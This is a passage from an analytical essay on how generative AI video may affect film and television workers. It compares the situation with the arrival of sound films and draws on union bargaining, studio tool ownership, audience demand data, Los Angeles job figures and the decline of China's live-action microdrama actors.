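Low-budget competition is much older than AI. *Obsession*, a horror film with many emerging actors and crew members, cost $750,000 and grossed more than $300 million, over 400 times its budget, according to Digital Trends. A low production budget also doesn't guarantee easy access to an audience. Edward Saatchi, the producer of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, presents it to cinemas as animation because his team first has to make cinema owners comfortable. London already had more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, which few three-person teams can match.

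Unions may therefore have more influence over distribution than over production. Netflix and Amazon belong to the AMPTP, so a union can try to bargain over the outside films they acquire. US labour law limits such bargaining because it generally forbids agreements that stop an employer from dealing with another company. Generative video differs from sound in its low entry costs, but these threaten union members only if audiences watch the cheaper work instead of theirs.

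### Learning from members' work

When musicians refused to record in 1942, companies could use only the recordings they already had. That supply ran low, and it included no songs written after the strike began. An AI model trained on old films can produce new scenes, so a union cannot stop it just by withholding future work. This may be the most important difference between generative video and recorded sound, because it weakens the tactic that won musicians the record royalty.

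Performers' unions object to this use of their members' work, and studios have sometimes joined them. TheWrap reports that both SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, opposed Sora. The alliance is limited because the studios wanted to protect films they owned, and a studio can object to unlicensed training while selling licences itself. Hannan points out that copyright helps crews even less, because designers can still be replaced even if it protects their designs from copying.

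Affleck's company, InterPositive, took another approach and filmed its own training material on a soundstage. Affleck says its models learn film-making techniques instead of performances. They can replace a background or correct the lighting. If smaller models like these prove good enough, studios may not need to train on actors' past work. Actors would then have less reason to worry about copying, but lighting and effects crews could lose just as many days of work.

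A model may also become dated, as the record companies' stockpiles did. Studios will want new stars, fashions and styles, which somebody has to create. Nobody yet knows how much new human work a model needs to stay useful, so it is hard to say how long a union would have to withhold that work before studios noticed.

### Employers that own the tools

Netflix bought InterPositive in March 2026, reportedly for as much as $600 million, according to Gerut. The year before, it had combined its effects and production operations under Eyeline. Google, an AI developer, has also taken its first stake in a film studio, Digital Trends reports.

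Companies have owned both films and film-making machines before. The Radio Corporation of America helped to found the RKO studio in 1928, partly to create a market for its sound equipment. But most studios and cinemas bought or leased sound equipment from outside suppliers, as studios later did with Avid's editing systems.

A studio that owns its tools keeps savings it would otherwise share with a supplier. It can also train a model on its own library without selling a licence, so the notice clauses in the 2026 contracts do not apply. But ownership helps unions in one way, because those that bargain with Netflix can ask it about an AI system it builds itself, whereas the AFM had no contract with the companies that made cinema loudspeakers.

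### What audiences will watch

Sound increased ticket sales, and cinemas without it lost customers to those that had it. Generative video has so far appealed to producers mainly because it saves money. Cinemas had scheduled more than 10,000 screenings of *Sanxingdui* for its opening day, but by that morning it had sold 80,000 yuan of tickets. The lowest ticket price was 20 yuan, so this was at most 4,000 tickets, or fewer than one for every two screenings. By the following Monday the film had taken about $180,000, or 12% of its cost, and cinemas keep part of that.

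The film's quality may have been the problem. Iris Yang, who saw a free preview, told AFP she would pay for an AI film that matched *Avatar*. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public accepts AI in short films but is very sceptical of it in major features. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) reports that an animated film that cost $200 became a hit in China, so a low budget alone does not put people off.

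Music streaming gives another reason not to assume that supply creates demand. In October 2026 the service Deezer reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025 as many as 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If that rate still applied, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

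Deezer's figures probably understate how popular AI music could become. The service labels AI tracks and excludes them from its recommendations, and new uploads compete with decades of older songs. A video service that promoted generated programmes could get a very different result.

Microdramas show that synthetic work can find a large audience. AFP reports that AI short dramas received more than 200 billion views in September 2026 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Oksana, an actress in China who has lost almost all her work because of AI, says she is "obsessed" with the dramas and falls asleep listening to them.

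A view may be a single 90-second episode that cost the viewer nothing, so it is much weaker evidence of demand than a cinema ticket. The contrast with *Sanxingdui* is consistent with people accepting lower quality when a programme is short and free. Streaming falls between free short episodes and cinema, because subscribers have already paid but can stop watching at any time. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* will be a better test of how paying audiences respond after its wider release.

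### Why Los Angeles has lost jobs

Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Hannan. A county report puts the loss higher. Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, gives the industry's 2025 average as 92,454 private payroll jobs, 36.3% below the 2022 peak. The two figures may use different dates or definitions of the industry. Payroll data count jobs, exclude self-employed people and do not record why a job ended.

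Measuring from the 2022 peak makes the fall look worse. The 2025 figure is 21.3% below 2019, which implies about 117,000 jobs in 2019 and 145,000 in 2022. Slightly more than half of the loss since 2022 therefore reversed growth from the previous three years, when streaming companies were ordering far more series.

Several causes are easier to identify than AI:

- **Strikes.** Writers or actors were on strike for at least 191 days in 2023. That explains much of the fall that year, but most of the work should have returned by 2025 if nothing else had changed.
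- **Fewer commissions.** The number of streaming series made nationally fell from 539 in 2022 to 414 in 2025, or by 23%. The business publisher Prof G Media reports that Disney has been cutting its content budget since 2023.
- **Production elsewhere.** The county's share of streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. It made about 98 series in 2025, compared with 143 if it had kept its earlier share.

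Theatrical film production in the county fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the report attributes more than three-quarters of that fall to lost market share. Everything else, including any effect of AI, therefore accounts for less than 13 of the 52 percentage points. The county's method counts films, not jobs. A film that uses AI to halve its crew still counts as one film, so the method could miss the kind of loss crews fear most.

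The decline has continued in 2026, when AI could have had more effect. Los Angeles had 4,171 days of location shooting in the third quarter, down 4.8% despite a larger state tax credit, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) links this to an international fall in production spending. Generated scenes could also reduce location shooting, but the total doesn't show whether scenes were filmed elsewhere, such as in Canada, or generated by computer.

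Mergers will make later figures harder to interpret. In August, the county estimated that Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which has since gone through, could put about 4,500 local film and television jobs at risk over three years, though officials stressed that this was not a layoff forecast (*Over 4K LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger*, 2026). Netflix also announced nearly 1,000 job cuts in October as part of wider "organizational changes" (Ortutay and Chapman, *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, 2026), but neither this figure nor the county's is evidence of job losses from AI.

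Interviews give more direct evidence of AI's effect on particular tasks, but they cover few people. In 2024, almost all of a dozen Hollywood editors and craftspeople told the *New York Times*, in an article reprinted by Artdaily, that AI had begun to displace them or soon could. The actor and director Tyler Perry said he had used AI on two films instead of relying extensively on make-up artists. The makers of the non-union children's cartoon *CoComelon* laid off most of its seven or eight writers, and a former employee said executives had discussed using AI. The company said it had no current plans to replace writers with AI, so the cause of job losses can be disputed even when the losses themselves are clear.

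Researchers could get a better answer by comparing paid days in each craft for similar programmes made with and without AI. The unions' health and pension plans receive payments based partly on hours worked, so some of the necessary records probably exist.

### The effect on Chinese actors

The link between AI and lost work is much clearer in China, because live-action microdramas disappeared as AI ones took over. CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene* (2026) reports that Junlin, a 24-year-old actress, worked seven days in June 2026, down from about 25 days a month that spring. Chen's *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (2026) cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that by July pay had fallen by more than 50% for leading actors and more than 80% for mid-tier ones.

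CCTV's figures measure pay, not the number of jobs, and Chen's account gives no details of how the broadcaster collected them. Investment in live-action microdramas was also shrinking, although cheap AI competition may have driven investors away. This evidence is less careful than the 1931 Washington count of musicians, which traced individual workers after they lost their jobs. Still, the size and speed of the fall make AI the most likely main cause.

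Some actors have found work playing characters for tourists, much as some cinema musicians moved to restaurants and hotels. Luo Xinyuan, 21, now works nearly 13 hours a day at a studio theme park in peak season. She finds it tiring but more stable than filming.

Generative video may affect Hollywood less severely for several reasons. The microdrama business was only a few years old, its crews made a feature-length story in about a week, and audiences expected little polish. China also has no independent unions, so actors could not bargain as SAG-AFTRA has. Their protection depends on the government, which has promised to support live-action microdramas and require human review of AI ones (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*), though reviewing a drama takes far fewer people than filming it.

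### Whether reinvested savings would protect jobs

Forecasts of job loss depend heavily on what studios do with the money they save. The editor Thomas Moore estimates that AI could eliminate a third of editors' workdays, but this assumes that the amount of editing stays the same. Sarandos says Netflix will probably reinvest its savings in more programmes, which would create some new work.

That would replace only part of the lost wages if much of the money went on computing. *The Cully Hill Boys* spent half its budget on tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. A scene might cost $1 million to film, all of it in wages. If AI halves the cost and half of what remains pays for computing, workers receive $250,000. A studio that spent the $500,000 it saved on conventional filming would raise total wages to $750,000. If it spent the money on another generated scene, wages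 would reach only $500,000. To keep wages at $1 million using generated scenes alone, it would have to make four scenes and spend $2 million, double the original cost.

The computing share could be much lower at a studio, since Higgsfield sells AI tools and had reason to use them heavily. Some generated shots also don't replace work that people would otherwise have done. IBC reports that Netflix told shareholders productions would have had to leave out certain key shots without AI. Counting generated shots would therefore overstate how much work people had lost.
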